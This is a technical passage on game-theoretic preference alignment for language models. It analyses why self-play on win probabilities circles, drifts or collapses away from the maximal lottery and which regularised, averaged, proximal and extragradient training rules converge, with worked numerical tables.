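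With log-odds payoffs and Bradley–Terry preferences, the regularised equilibrium is the RLHF policy, which is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/τ). This follows from a result of Koriyama and Liang for any payoff that is a difference of rewards. If the reference policy is uniform and τ = 1, this policy is also the preference-matching policy. The penalty can thus produce preference matching where the payoff alone could not, but only for Bradley–Terry preferences and a reference policy unlike any real language model.

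Maximising the raw probability of winning can produce a different policy from maximising reward, even when a reward model fits the preferences perfectly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three responses have rewards 0, log 9 and log 2, and the policy must return the first response exactly twice as often as the second. Mixing the first two gives the highest average reward, 0.73, compared with 0.69 for always returning the third. Yet the third response beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. A strong KL penalty can act as a soft version of this constraint, so the two objectives can favour different policies even when the preferences contain no cycle.

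### What the penalty weakens

The maximal lottery wins at least half the time against every opponent. The regularised equilibrium has the same guarantee only after the penalties are included. For an opponent q, this means

P(π ≻ q) ≥ 1/2 − τ [KL(q ‖ π_ref) − KL(π ‖ π_ref)].

If q always returns a response with a reference probability of one in a thousand, its divergence from the reference model is 6.9. With τ = 0.01, the equilibrium wins against q at least 43% of the time. With τ = 0.1, this lower bound can fall below zero, where it guarantees nothing. The guarantee is therefore weakest against responses that the reference model rarely produces, however much people like them.

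Condorcet consistency also fails, because every response that the reference policy can produce keeps a positive probability. Suppose 60% of people prefer y to z, but the reference policy returns y 10% of the time and z the rest. The equilibrium odds of y are then (1/9) × exp(0.1/τ), so the policy returns y, the Condorcet winner, 23% of the time when τ = 0.1 and more than 99.9% of the time when τ = 0.01. Responses outside the Smith set keep some probability for the same reason.

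Cloning consistency now depends on the reference policy. If eight paraphrases of B share the reference probability that B had alone, and annotators split evenly between them, A and C keep their weights. If the reference policy is instead uniform over all ten responses, the paraphrases start with 80% of the probability. With τ = 0.1, their combined share at equilibrium is 75%, compared with 44% for B alone.

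## Why does training on raw win probabilities circle, drift or collapse?

The maximal lottery is the equilibrium of the game whose payoffs are raw win probabilities, but a policy trained step by step on those payoffs may not reach it. The policy can *circle* the lottery at a constant distance, *drift* away in a widening spiral, or *collapse*, so that one response gets nearly all the probability and keeps it. These failures have different causes, and only collapse can also occur when people's preferences form a consistent ranking.

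### The simplest self-play rule

Take a policy that trains against itself. At each step, the rule multiplies every response's probability by a factor that grows with its chance of beating the current policy, then rescales:

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) exp(η (Pπ_t)(y)) / Z_t.

Here η is the step size and Z_t is the total before rescaling. Game theorists call this rule *multiplicative weights*. Running IPO repeatedly with τ = 1/η gives the same rule if the latest policy is both the reference policy and the source of comparisons.

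The table shows the rule applied to the five annotators with η = 10, starting from an even split. Their maximal lottery, p*, gives A 20%, B 60% and C 20%. The last column shows the KL divergence from p* to the current policy.

| Step | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | KL(p* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 15 | 29 | 56 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 3 | 39 | 58 | 0.42 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 80 | 20 | 0.62 |
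| 8 | 5 | 95 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 11 | 49 | 51 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| 13 | 86 | 12 | 1.6 | 1.16 |
| 15 | 23 | 1.1 | 76 | 2.11 |
| 16 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 97 | 2.54 |

C takes the lead first because it does best against an even mixture. Once C is common, B gains because it beats C. Then A overtakes B, and C overtakes A, for the same reason. Each step moves the policy further from the lottery.

### Why the distance never falls

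The growing distance does not depend on the starting point or on the step size. Suppose that p* gives every response some probability. Substituting the update rule into the KL divergence gives

KL(p* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(p* ‖ π_t) = log Z_t − η Σ_y p*(y)(Pπ_t)(y).

The sum on the right is the lottery's chance of beating the current policy. A maximal lottery that gives every response positive probability wins exactly half the time against each of them, so the sum is 1/2 whatever the current policy is.

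The other term, log Z_t, is the logarithm of the average of exp(η (Pπ_t)(y)) over responses drawn from π_t. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so

log Z_t ≥ η Σ_y π_t(y)(Pπ_t)(y) = η/2.

The last equality holds because a policy wins half the time against itself. The change in KL divergence is therefore zero or positive. It is zero only if every response has the same chance of beating the current policy, in which case the policy is already a maximal lottery.

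For small steps, the increase is about η²/2 times the variance of the responses' win probabilities under the current policy. At the even split, the win probabilities from the five annotators are 0.433, 0.5 and 0.567, with a variance of about 0.003. For η = 10, the approximation gives 0.148, and the actual increase is 0.143.

Reducing the step size η slows the drift but doesn't stop it. Near the five annotators' lottery, one lap takes about 81 steps with η = 1, and the KL divergence grows by 63% per lap. With η = 0.1, a lap takes about 810 steps and the divergence grows by 5%.

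In the limit of infinitely small steps, the rule becomes the *replicator dynamic*, a standard model of evolution in which a strategy spreads at a rate equal to its advantage over the population average:

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) [(Pπ)(y) − 1/2].

The rate of change of KL(p* ‖ π) is then −Σ_y p*(y)[(Pπ)(y) − 1/2], which is zero because the lottery p* wins half the time against every response. With three responses, the policy moves around a closed curve on which the KL divergence is constant.

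*From Darwin to Poincaré and von Neumann* (Boone and Piliouras, 2019) characterises this dynamic for any number of strategies. If some equilibrium uses every strategy, almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. If none does, the strategies that no equilibrium uses die out. So if there is a Condorcet winner, every other response dies out and the policy converges to the winner. If the lottery mixes only some of the responses, the others die out and the policy circles among those that remain.

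Changing the form of the update does not remove the circling. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) proves that, in continuous time, two players in a zero-sum game show the same recurrence under a wide family of learning rules that includes multiplicative weights.

### What happens near the edge

With steps of a fixed size, the distance grows without limit, as Cheung proved in *Multiplicative Weights Updates with Constant Step-Size in Graphical Constant-Sum Games* (2018). The theorem is about games with two or more players, but it also covers self-play, because two players who start from the same policy in a symmetric game make identical updates.

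Assume that the lottery is unique and suppose, for contradiction, that the KL divergence stays below some ceiling. The divergence also never falls below its starting value, so the policy stays in a region that excludes both the lottery and the edge of the space, where some response has probability zero. Within that region, each step increases the divergence by at least some fixed positive amount, so it exceeds the ceiling after finitely many steps, which is a contradiction. Therefore, for any positive threshold, there is a step after which at least one response always has probability below it, though not necessarily the same response each time.

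Cheung also shows that if the steps are small enough, at least two of the probabilities in the game fall arbitrarily close to zero and recover above a fixed level infinitely often, so the near-extinctions are not permanent. Bailey and Piliouras independently found the same movement away from equilibrium in *Multiplicative Weights Update in Zero-Sum Games* (2018). According to Cheung, their result covers a wider family of rules and allows step sizes that shrink slowly.

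The *average iterate* behaves much better than the *last iterate*. For the five annotators in continuous time, the log-ratio of B to A changes at the rate 0.5π(C) − 0.1. The ratio returns to its starting value after one lap, so the average of π(C) over the lap is exactly 0.2. The same argument gives 0.6 for B. Even with the very large steps in the table, the policies from step 0 to step 15 average 25% A, 55% B and 20% C.

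Cai, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* that classical convergence theorems for self-play mostly concern this average. They list language model alignment among the applications. A developer who stops at step 16 and deploys the final model has a policy that gives C 97% of the time. If the step size never shrinks, the standard guarantee for the average leaves an error proportional to the step size, and Cheung notes that the analysis behind it does not settle whether the average converges.

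### Fixed opponents and sampling noise

Freezing the opponent stops the rotation, but the policy then converges to the best reply to that opponent instead of the maximal lottery. If the opponent always mixes A, B and C evenly, each response's win probability is constant, and the response with the highest one keeps gaining probability. With η = 10, C has 99.9% of the probability after ten steps. Only an opponent that plays the maximal lottery leaves every response equally good. If the developer keeps freezing the newly trained policy as the next opponent and training again, the best reply changes from C to B, then to A, then back to C.

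Sampling adds a different problem, because real training estimates win probabilities from a limited number of responses, whereas the table uses exact ones. Suppose the policy is already at the lottery and one update with η = 10 uses a single sampled opponent response. If that response is C, the policy jumps from 20%, 60% and 20% to 0.5%, 89% and 11%. The noise in the win probabilities averages out, but it still increases the policy's average distance from the lottery. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) studies players who learn from sampled actions and uses the same KL divergence to show that they tend towards strategies near the edge.

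When a response's probability is close to zero, sampling noise can turn drift into permanent collapse. At step 11 in the table, C has a probability of about 0.12%, so a batch of 64 sampled responses contains no C about 93% of the time. In the exact calculation, C recovers because its odds against A grow up to twentyfold per step once A dominates. If training updates only the responses it samples, this growth may not happen. Without C, no remaining response beats A, and after five more steps A has more than 99% of the probability. The result looks like successful convergence, although four of the five annotators prefer C to A.

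A multiplicative rule cannot raise a response's probability if it is exactly zero. A language model rarely assigns exactly zero to any response, but one that would appear once in a billion samples is effectively absent from training too.

### Softmax policy gradients

Most reinforcement learning for language models does not use multiplicative weights. It adjusts the model's parameters along the gradient of expected reward. In the simplest case, each response has its own parameter θ(y), and the policy is the *softmax* of these parameters: π(y) is proportional to exp(θ(y)). If the policy trains against a frozen copy of itself, the gradient for each response is

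π(y) [(Pπ)(y) − 1/2].

The replicator dynamic raises θ(y) at the rate in the brackets. The softmax gradient multiplies that rate by π(y), so it changes the parameters of rare responses very slowly. At step 13 in the table, C has a probability of 1.6% and a strong advantage, but a softmax gradient would raise its parameter about 60 times more slowly than multiplicative weights. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) found in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* that standard softmax gradients can perform poorly even when the environment changes only mildly.

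Because of the extra factor, theorems about the replicator dynamic do not automatically apply to softmax policy gradient. *On the Evolutionary Dynamics of Soft-Max Policy Gradient in Multi-Agent Games* (Bernasconi, Cacciamani et al., 2022) shows that the gradient follows the replicator dynamic of a different game, whose payoffs depend nonlinearly on the policy. The paper's results for the continuous-time version depend on the opponent.

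Against a fixed opponent with a single best reply, the policy always converges to that reply, and the remaining loss falls in proportion to 1/t. With three or more responses, some initialisations are bad, meaning that a worse response at first becomes more likely relative to the best one. An even split is never a bad initialisation, but in a zero-sum game with a unique equilibrium that uses every response, any other starting policy is bad against some opponent. A policy that has just swung towards one response can therefore be slow to adapt to the next.

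Bernasconi and colleagues prove that when two policies train against each other, the dynamic preserves a suitable measure of volume. If all the starting points in a small region converged to one equilibrium, the region's volume would shrink to zero, so an equilibrium that uses every response cannot attract all the policies around it. Bernasconi and colleagues also ran groups of ten nearby starting points on rock-paper-scissors for 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1. The largest distance within each group approached the maximum possible, so tiny initial differences determined where each run ended.

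The volume theorem applies to two separate policies. For a single policy in self-play, Bernasconi and colleagues prove convergence near an *evolutionarily stable* mixture, one that does strictly better against nearby mixtures than they do against themselves. A full-support maximal lottery fails this test because it only breaks even against every mixture. Linearising the gradient around such a lottery gives a pure rotation, as with the replicator dynamic, so any fixed step size again pushes nearby policies outwards. None of these results covers a real language model, where all responses share the same weights, so a change to one response changes others.

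### Repeated rounds of IPO and DPO

Developers often train in rounds. They collect comparisons of the current model's responses, fit a new model and start again. The one-shot IPO solution depends on who supplies the comparisons, and in repeated training that supplier is partly the previous solution. Chen and colleagues model this loop with two parameters between zero and one:

- α is the weight of the current policy in the reference policy, with the rest on a fixed reference π_ref;
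- λ is the share of comparison responses that come from the current policy, with the rest from a fixed source π_0.

Each round solves IPO exactly. Writing β = 1/τ, the next policy is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^α π_ref(y)^(1−α) exp(β (Pμ_t)(y)), where μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π_0.

With α = λ = 1, this is the multiplicative rule with η = β. With α = 0, every round returns to the same reference policy.

If all comparisons come from the current policy, a fixed point of the loop is a regularised equilibrium with penalty τ(1 − α) instead of τ. Refreshing the reference policy therefore weakens the penalty, from 0.1 to 0.01 when τ = 0.1 and α = 0.9. Comparisons from a fixed source move the fixed point towards responses with high Borda scores against that source.

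Chen and colleagues analyse a symmetric cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 1/2 + a, and both π_ref and π_0 are uniform. The even mixture is then a fixed point for every α and λ. Near it, one round rotates a small deviation and multiplies its length by the square root of α² + a²β²λ²/3. The even mixture is therefore unstable, and nearby policies keep oscillating, if

α² + a²β²λ²/3 > 1.

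The two terms cause separate problems. With α = 1, as in pure self-play, their sum exceeds one for any positive step. With a smaller α, the fixed reference pulls the policy back, and the loop fails only if the steps are too large for that pull to correct.

A second theorem gives a condition under which the loop converges from every starting point, for any preference matrix:

α + (βλ/2) ‖P − 1/2‖₂ < 1.

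P − 1/2 is the matrix P with one half subtracted from every entry, and its norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For the symmetric cycle, the norm is √3·a. The next table gives both thresholds for a = 0.1, which makes each majority 60%, when all comparisons are drawn from the current policy (λ = 1).

| α | Proven to converge if τ is above | Even mixture unstable if τ is below |
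|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.058 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| 0.99 | 8.7 | 0.41 |
| 1 | no value | any value |

Drawing half of the comparisons from the fixed source halves every threshold. Between the two columns' thresholds, small deviations from the even mixture die out, but the theorem does not guarantee convergence from policies far from it. The gap is wide when α is large because the convergence condition must hold for the worst possible policy, whereas the instability condition applies only near the even mixture.

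The five annotators' cycle is less stable because C beats A so heavily. With a fixed uniform reference and λ = 1, the loop is stable near its fixed point at τ = 0.1, where deviations shrink by about 14% per round. When τ is below about 0.084, deviations grow. A weak penalty brings the regularised equilibrium close to the maximal lottery, but this loop cannot reach the equilibria that are closest to it.

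DPO becomes unstable sooner than IPO. Chen and colleagues derive the condition α² + 16a²β²λ²/3 ≥ 1 for DPO, which makes its instability thresholds for τ four times as high because Bradley–Terry rewards have a larger scale. In the symmetric cycle with a fixed reference, λ = 1 and τ = 0.1, repeated IPO settles on the even mixture, but repeated DPO keeps oscillating.

### Collapse when preferences are consistent

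The same loop behaves differently when the responses have a consistent ranking. Chen and colleagues consider *strongly transitive* preferences, which never weaken as responses get further apart in the ranking, and assume that no two responses perform identically against every opponent. They prove that, with α = 1, the top response's probability tends to one. The policy's *entropy*, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability, eventually falls every round and tends to zero.

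With α below 1, some probability remains on the other responses, but it can be tiny. Suppose 60% of people prefer y to z, the reference policy gives them equal probability and τ = 0.1. The log-odds of y settle at 0.1/(τ(1 − α)), so the final policy gives y 73% of the time if α = 0, 88% if α = 0.5 and 99.995% if α = 0.9. A reference policy that favours z lowers these log-odds by a constant, which matters less as α approaches 1.

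Chen and colleagues describe this collapse as more concerning than oscillation. Whether it is a failure depends on the goal. The top response is a Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery also gives it all the probability, and a developer who wants that lottery has it. The collapse is harmful if the developer relied on the KL penalty to preserve variety or keep the model close to a trusted one. By contrast, when sampling noise eliminates C from the five annotators' cycle, the policy collapses onto a response that loses to C by four votes to one, and this outcome matches no majority-based target.

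Refreshing the reference policy too rarely can also cause collapse. In *GARIP*, Savcı (2026) trains agents on board games and other two-player games, and penalizes them for moving away from a reference policy, which is an earlier version of their own policy. When the reference policy is too old, the penalty pulls the agent back towards a strategy that a new opponent can exploit. When the reference policy was refreshed every 200 updates, 10 of 40 runs collapsed.

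### The HelpSteer experiment

Chen and colleagues tested the theory beyond a symmetric cycle by building preference matrices from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people scored 35,331 responses on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They chose four responses for each of 7,497 prompts. For each pair, they picked one of the five attributes at random and set the preference probability to σ(s − s'), where s and s' are the responses' scores on that attribute.

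The preferences can form a cycle because different pairs are compared on different attributes. The procedure gave 118 cyclic matrices and 4,924 strongly transitive ones, and Chen and colleagues excluded the remaining 2,455.

In the experiment, Chen and colleagues applied the update formula directly to each four-by-four matrix for 3,000 rounds, without training a language model. They started from a uniform policy, with a uniform reference and λ = 0.5. For the cyclic matrices, they measured how much each response's probability varied over time after an initial period. The variation was near zero when α and βλ were small, and on average it rose as either increased. At high settings it also differed greatly between matrices, as one would expect when the threshold depends on the size of the majorities. Oscillation therefore also occurs in cycles other than the symmetric one in the theorem.

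On the strongly transitive matrices, the final entropy fell towards zero as α or βλ increased, consistent with the collapse theorem. When Chen and colleagues varied λ separately, a higher λ slightly *raised* the final entropy, and λ has no effect in the example with two responses. These results fit less well with their claim that on-policy sampling is a cause of collapse. There is stronger evidence that large steps and a self-refreshing reference cause it.

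In a further test, Chen and colleagues estimated each preference probability from only five simulated comparisons and kept the estimate fixed for the whole run. They repeated this 50 times per setting for one cyclic and one transitive matrix. Convergence, oscillation and collapse all still occurred. The timing of strong oscillations varied so much between repetitions that averaging the runs would have hidden them. Averaging real training runs could likewise make a circling policy look stable. Because the estimates stayed fixed, the test does not show the effects of fresh sampling noise in every round, which can eliminate a response.

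### What the majorities alone can predict

Simulating a training run requires the size of every majority, but a developer who knows only which response wins each comparison can still make some predictions. These results define a *preference graph*, with an arrow from each response to every response that beats it. If there are no exact ties, the Smith set is the only group of responses that can all reach one another along the arrows and that no arrow leaves.

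Under the replicator dynamic, the total probability of the Smith set rises as long as any response outside it remains, because its members beat every outside response and break even against one another on average. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) proves that the dynamic has one smallest *attractor*, a region that draws in all nearby policies and holds them close. In self-play, this attractor is the set of all mixtures of responses in the Smith set. The same response wins each pairing whether payoffs are raw probabilities, log-odds or win-or-lose, so switching between them does not change the attractor.

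The attractor can be much larger than the target. For the five annotators, it contains every possible policy because all three responses are in the Smith set. *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning* (Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos, 2026) proves a general version for a broad class of continuous-time learning rules, including multiplicative weights. If every outcome of a game can be reached from every other through profitable changes by one player at a time, no region smaller than the whole strategy space is an attractor. The direction of the majorities therefore rules out stable convergence to the lottery under these rules, whatever the margins.

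In games with more than two players, the graph is less informative. *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph* (2022) argued that the graph fundamentally governs long-run behaviour, and other researchers had wrongly conjectured that it determines all the smallest attractors. Abbadi and colleagues confirm that a region can be stable only if no player can gain by a change that leads out of it. They also prove that this condition is sufficient when the region comes from restricting each player to some of their options. But they construct a three-player game in which a more irregular region meets the condition and nearby policies still drift away. Whether such a region is stable depends on the size of the payoffs. The counterexample does not apply directly to the preference game, which has two players and is zero-sum.

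Even in the preference game, the arrows do not determine which members of the Smith set survive. In the budget example from Brandl and Brandt, D is in the Smith set, but its heavy losses to A and C keep it out of the maximal lottery, so the replicator dynamic eliminates it. If D beat B by 80 votes and lost to A and C by 2 each, every arrow would point the same way, but D would survive and A would die out.

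## Which training rules reach the equilibrium mixture?

Plain self-play moves away from the maximal lottery because each update responds to the current policy, which the update then changes. Several modified rules do converge, by averaging past policies, pulling each step back towards a reference policy, moving that reference policy during training, or responding to a forecast of the next policy. A rule that keeps a fixed penalty reaches the regularised equilibrium instead of the maximal lottery. Most of the proofs assume exact win probabilities and a policy that can set the probability of each response separately.

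### Averaging past policies

The oldest remedy leaves the update alone and changes what the developer keeps. An algorithm's *regret* after T steps is the extra payoff it would have earned by always giving the single response that looks best in hindsight. In self-play, a policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the regret is

Reg(T) = max_y Σ_t P(y ≻ π_t) − T/2.

An algorithm is *no-regret* if Reg(T)/T tends to zero whatever the opponents do. Multiplicative weights is no-regret if its step size is tuned to the length of the run.

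Let π̄ be the average of the T policies. The chance that y beats π̄ is the average of its chances against the individual policies, so for every response y

P(y ≻ π̄) ≤ 1/2 + Reg(T)/T.

No response can therefore beat the average policy by much, and the average approaches a maximal lottery even if the individual policies keep circling.

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) builds Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO) on this result. Earlier methods trained two policies against each other, but Swamy and colleagues prove that one is enough because the two would make identical updates. In SPO, the reward for a response is its win rate against other responses from the current policy. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024) presents an independently developed method for language models that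 uses the same game and has almost the same name.

The guarantee improves slowly with the number of steps, T. For multiplicative weights with n responses, the standard bound on Reg(T)/T is √(log n/(2T)). With three responses, it takes about 5,500 steps to ensure that nothing beats the average more than 51% of the time. With 10⁵⁰⁰ possible responses, it takes about 5.8 million. Swamy and colleagues prove a faster rate, proportional to 1/T, when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin.

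Keeping the average also takes a lot of storage. The theoretical version of SPO returns a mixture of all the policies, which for a language model means storing every checkpoint and picking one at random for each prompt. Averaging the checkpoints' weights does not give the same mixture. *Fictitious play*, an older method in which each new policy is the best reply to the average of all earlier ones, also requires storing every checkpoint, and it must sample from the whole history during training.

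The practical version of SPO instead returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data, and the theorem does not cover that checkpoint. In the earlier run of multiplicative weights on the five annotators' preferences, the average of steps 0 to 15 wins at least 48% of the time against each response. The policy at step 16, which nearly always gives C, wins only 40% of the time against B. Validation cannot reliably rule out such a policy when preferences are cyclic, because the best-scoring checkpoint depends on the opponents in the validation set.

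### Pulling each step back towards a reference policy

The KL penalty can make the last policy converge, so the developer has no history to store. The simplest version adds the penalty to the self-play update:

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ) exp(η (Pπ_t)(y)).

Optimisation researchers call this *online mirror descent* on the regularised game. It has the same form as the repeated IPO that Chen and colleagues analysed, with all comparisons drawn from the current policy, so it too settles at the regularised equilibrium only if the steps are small enough. For the five annotators, in suitable coordinates, each step multiplies the length of a small deviation from the equilibrium by

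√((1 − ητ)² + η²ω²), where ω² = π(A)π(B)π(C)/4 at the equilibrium.

With τ = 0.01 and a uniform reference policy, this factor is below one when η is less than about 3.3. Solving IPO completely in every round corresponds to η = 1/τ = 100, which is why repeated IPO diverged under a weak penalty. Smaller steps prevent the divergence, but convergence is still slow when the penalty is weak. At the best step size, a deviation takes 83 steps to halve when τ = 0.01 but shrinks by 35% in a single step when τ = 0.1.

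Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced with Nash learning, changes the opponent as well. Each step has three parts.

1. Blend the current policy with the reference policy into a *geometric mixture*, π̃_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) π_ref(y)^(ητ).
2. Compute each response's probability of beating π̃_t.
3. Set π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π̃_t(y) exp(η (Pπ̃_t)(y)).

A geometric mixture averages log-probabilities. If the current policy splits two responses 90–10, the reference policy splits them 50–50, and ητ = 1/2, then the odds of 9 to 1 become 3 to 1, so π̃_t splits them 75–25.

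The choice of opponent makes the convergence proof short. Let π* be the regularised equilibrium. Blending gives

KL(π* ‖ π̃_t) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + ητ [KL(π* ‖ π_ref) − KL(π̃_t ‖ π_ref)].

The exponential step then adds at most η[1/2 − P(π* ≻ π̃_t)] plus an error of order η². The terms multiplied by η add up to one half minus the regularised payoff of π* against π̃_t. That payoff is never below one half, because π* is the equilibrium, so these terms cannot increase the divergence. What remains is

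KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

With a constant step, the error term leaves a floor of 2η/τ. The floor reflects a real bias, since Nash-MD with constant η settles on the best reply to the blended policy instead of the best reply to itself. In the extreme case η = 1/τ, the blend is the reference policy and every step returns the IPO solution against it. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step as η_t = 2/(τ(t + 2)), which gives

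KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T + 1)).

The next table shows the results of running Nash-MD with these steps on the five annotators' preferences, starting from an even split, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1.

| Step | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | KL(π* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 15 | 29 | 56 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 14 | 34 | 52 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 14 | 41 | 45 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 15 | 44 | 41 | 0.002 |
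| 20 | 16 | 44 | 40 | 0.0005 |
| Equilibrium | 17 | 44 | 39 | 0 |

The first step is identical to that of plain self-play with η = 10, which was giving C 97% of the time by step 16. Here the policy settles instead, with A's share 2.3 percentage points below its equilibrium value at step 10 and 1.1 points below at step 20. The theorem guarantees only much slower convergence than this run shows, because its bound falls below the starting divergence only after about 12,000 steps.

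Nash-MD needs only the current policy, the reference policy and the preference model in memory. Sampling from the geometric mixture of the two policies is difficult because the normalizing constant is a sum over all possible responses. A common approximation mixes the two policies' next-token probabilities instead, which requires running both policies for every token.

The neural-network version, Nash-MD-PG, uses a policy gradient and keeps the blending weight fixed, which leaves a small bias. If the reference policy has a weight of 0.25 in the opponent, the stationary policy for the five annotators with τ = 0.1 is 16% A, 43% B and 41% C. A weight of zero gives ordinary self-play, and a weight of one gives the best reply to the reference policy. A variant, Nash-EMA, uses a moving average of past network parameters as the opponent to roughly approximate the average of past policies.

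### Online IPO is regularised self-play

Online IPO follows the same self-play gradient with a loss that looks like ordinary supervised learning. It uses the IPO loss but draws both responses in each pair from the current policy. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) proved in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* that its expected gradient points in the same direction as that of regularised self-play.

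Write h(y) for the log-ratio log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). For a pair y and y', the average target of the IPO loss is (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ. Holding the sampling distribution fixed while differentiating, the expected gradient is

2 E[(h(y) − h(y') − (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ) (∇log π(y) − ∇log π(y'))].

Swapping y and y' reverses the sign of both factors, so the two halves of the second bracket contribute equally. It is enough to keep ∇log π(y) and double the result. Averaging over y' replaces P(y ≻ y') with (Pπ)(y) and h(y') with a constant. The constant drops out because ∇log π(y) averages to zero under π. This leaves

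−(4/τ) E[((Pπ)(y) − 1/2 − τ h(y)) ∇log π(y)].

Apart from the factor −4/τ, this is the gradient of the regularised self-play payoff, which is the policy's payoff against a frozen copy of itself minus the KL penalty. Gradient descent on the online IPO loss is therefore gradient ascent on this payoff. The algebra does not depend on how the policy is parameterised, so the equivalence holds for neural networks as well as tables of probabilities.

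Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, show that the match extends from average gradients to individual sampled ones, which agree, up to scaling and clipping, with a standard policy-gradient estimator that uses two responses per prompt. Because online IPO updates the probabilities of both responses in a pair, its gradient can be less noisy than that of Nash-MD-PG, which updates only one. Calandriello and colleagues also propose a hybrid, IPO-MD, that draws the pairs from Nash-MD's geometric mixture.

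Unlike online IPO, online DPO is not equivalent to the regularised game. With two responses, online DPO and the game share a stationary point only if the preference is a tie. If 60% of people prefer y to y' and the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, online IPO settles at log-odds of 0.1/τ for y, and online DPO at 0.41/τ. When preferences fit a Bradley–Terry model, the RLHF policy is a stationary point of online DPO.

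A training rule with the right stationary point may still not reach it. Tiapkin and colleagues prove convergence for online IPO, including for policies with shared parameters. With exact gradients, the shortfall in the regularised game shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a floor set by how well the network can represent the policies. The proof requires a sufficiently strong penalty. When the policy is a table of probabilities, the minimum penalty depends on the reference probability of the rarest response, which is extremely small for a language model. Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether this condition is necessary or an artefact of the proof.

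### Moving the anchor

A fixed reference policy keeps the result away from the maximal lottery. The *proximal-point method* removes this bias by solving a series of penalised games and making each solution the reference policy for the next. The regularised equilibrium with π_k as its reference policy satisfies

π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_k(y) exp((Pπ_{k+1})(y)/τ).

This is multiplicative weights with η = 1/τ, except that the win probabilities are against the *new* policy instead of the old one. The change reverses the argument that plain self-play always drifts outwards. Let p* be a maximal lottery and Z the rescaling constant. Then

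KL(p* ‖ π_{k+1}) − KL(p* ‖ π_k) = log Z − P(p* ≻ π_{k+1})/τ.

The last term is at least 1/(2τ), because p* wins at least half the time. Solving the update for π_k gives log Z = −log E[exp(−(Pπ_{k+1})(y)/τ)], with y drawn from the new policy. By Jensen's inequality, log Z is at most 1/(2τ). The divergence therefore never rises, at any penalty strength.

The table shows the results of this method for the five annotators, with each inner game solved exactly at τ = 0.1. The exponent is the same as in the plain self-play run that spiralled outwards.

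| Outer step | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | KL(p* ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 17 | 44 | 39 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 12 | 56 | 32 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 11 | 65 | 24 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 13 | 69 | 18 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 20 | 65 | 15 | 0.01 |
| Maximal lottery | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 |

The policy still circles the lottery, but now it spirals inwards. Near the lottery, each outer step removes 37.5% of the remaining divergence. With τ = 0.01, each step would remove 98%, but each inner game would be much harder to solve.

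COMAL follows this scheme for language models, and magnetic preference optimisation (MPO) belongs to the same family. According to Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, MPO converges to the regularised equilibrium at a geometric rate, but in the unregularised game it is only guaranteed to converge eventually, with no bound on the number of steps.

Tiapkin and colleagues use a moving anchor only to make the inner games easier. Their method keeps the original reference policy with penalty τ and adds a second penalty towards the previous outer policy, so it still converges to the regularised equilibrium. If the second penalty is τ/s, each outer step divides the divergence by at least 1 + s/2. A second penalty of 10τ therefore guarantees a reduction of about 5% per outer step. The method avoids the minimum-penalty condition in their proof for plain online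 IPO. The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the separate inner loops with a slowly moving average of the network's weights, so it keeps three models: the current policy, the moving average and the reference policy.

How quickly the anchor follows the policy affects whether training reaches the equilibrium. Savcı compares a snapshot refreshed every K updates with a running average that gives the newest policy a weight of ρ. The snapshot's age rises from zero to K, with a mean of K/2, while the running average has a steady lag of about 1/ρ. In Savcı's experiments, collapse depended on the maximum lag, so a snapshot with K = 200 was riskier than a running average with the same mean lag of 100. Savcı proves that anchoring to the running average converges when training starts close enough to an equilibrium that uses every option. Convergence from any starting point remains a conjecture, and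 in larger games a strong anchor sometimes made the policy and its average agree too early, at a point away from the equilibrium.

### Looking ahead

The proximal step is stable because it uses win probabilities against the next policy, but the algorithm has not yet computed that policy. *Extragradient* methods estimate it with a trial step. They measure the win probabilities against the trial policy, then return to the current policy and use those probabilities to take the real step.

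The effect is easiest to see near the five annotators' lottery without a penalty. There, a small step of size η rotates a deviation from the lottery by about x = ηω, where ω² = 0.006. The plain update multiplies the deviation's squared length by 1 + x², and the extragradient update by 1 − x² + x⁴, which is below one when x is less than one. With η = 1, the extragradient update reduces the KL divergence by about 38% per lap, while plain self-play increases it by 63%.

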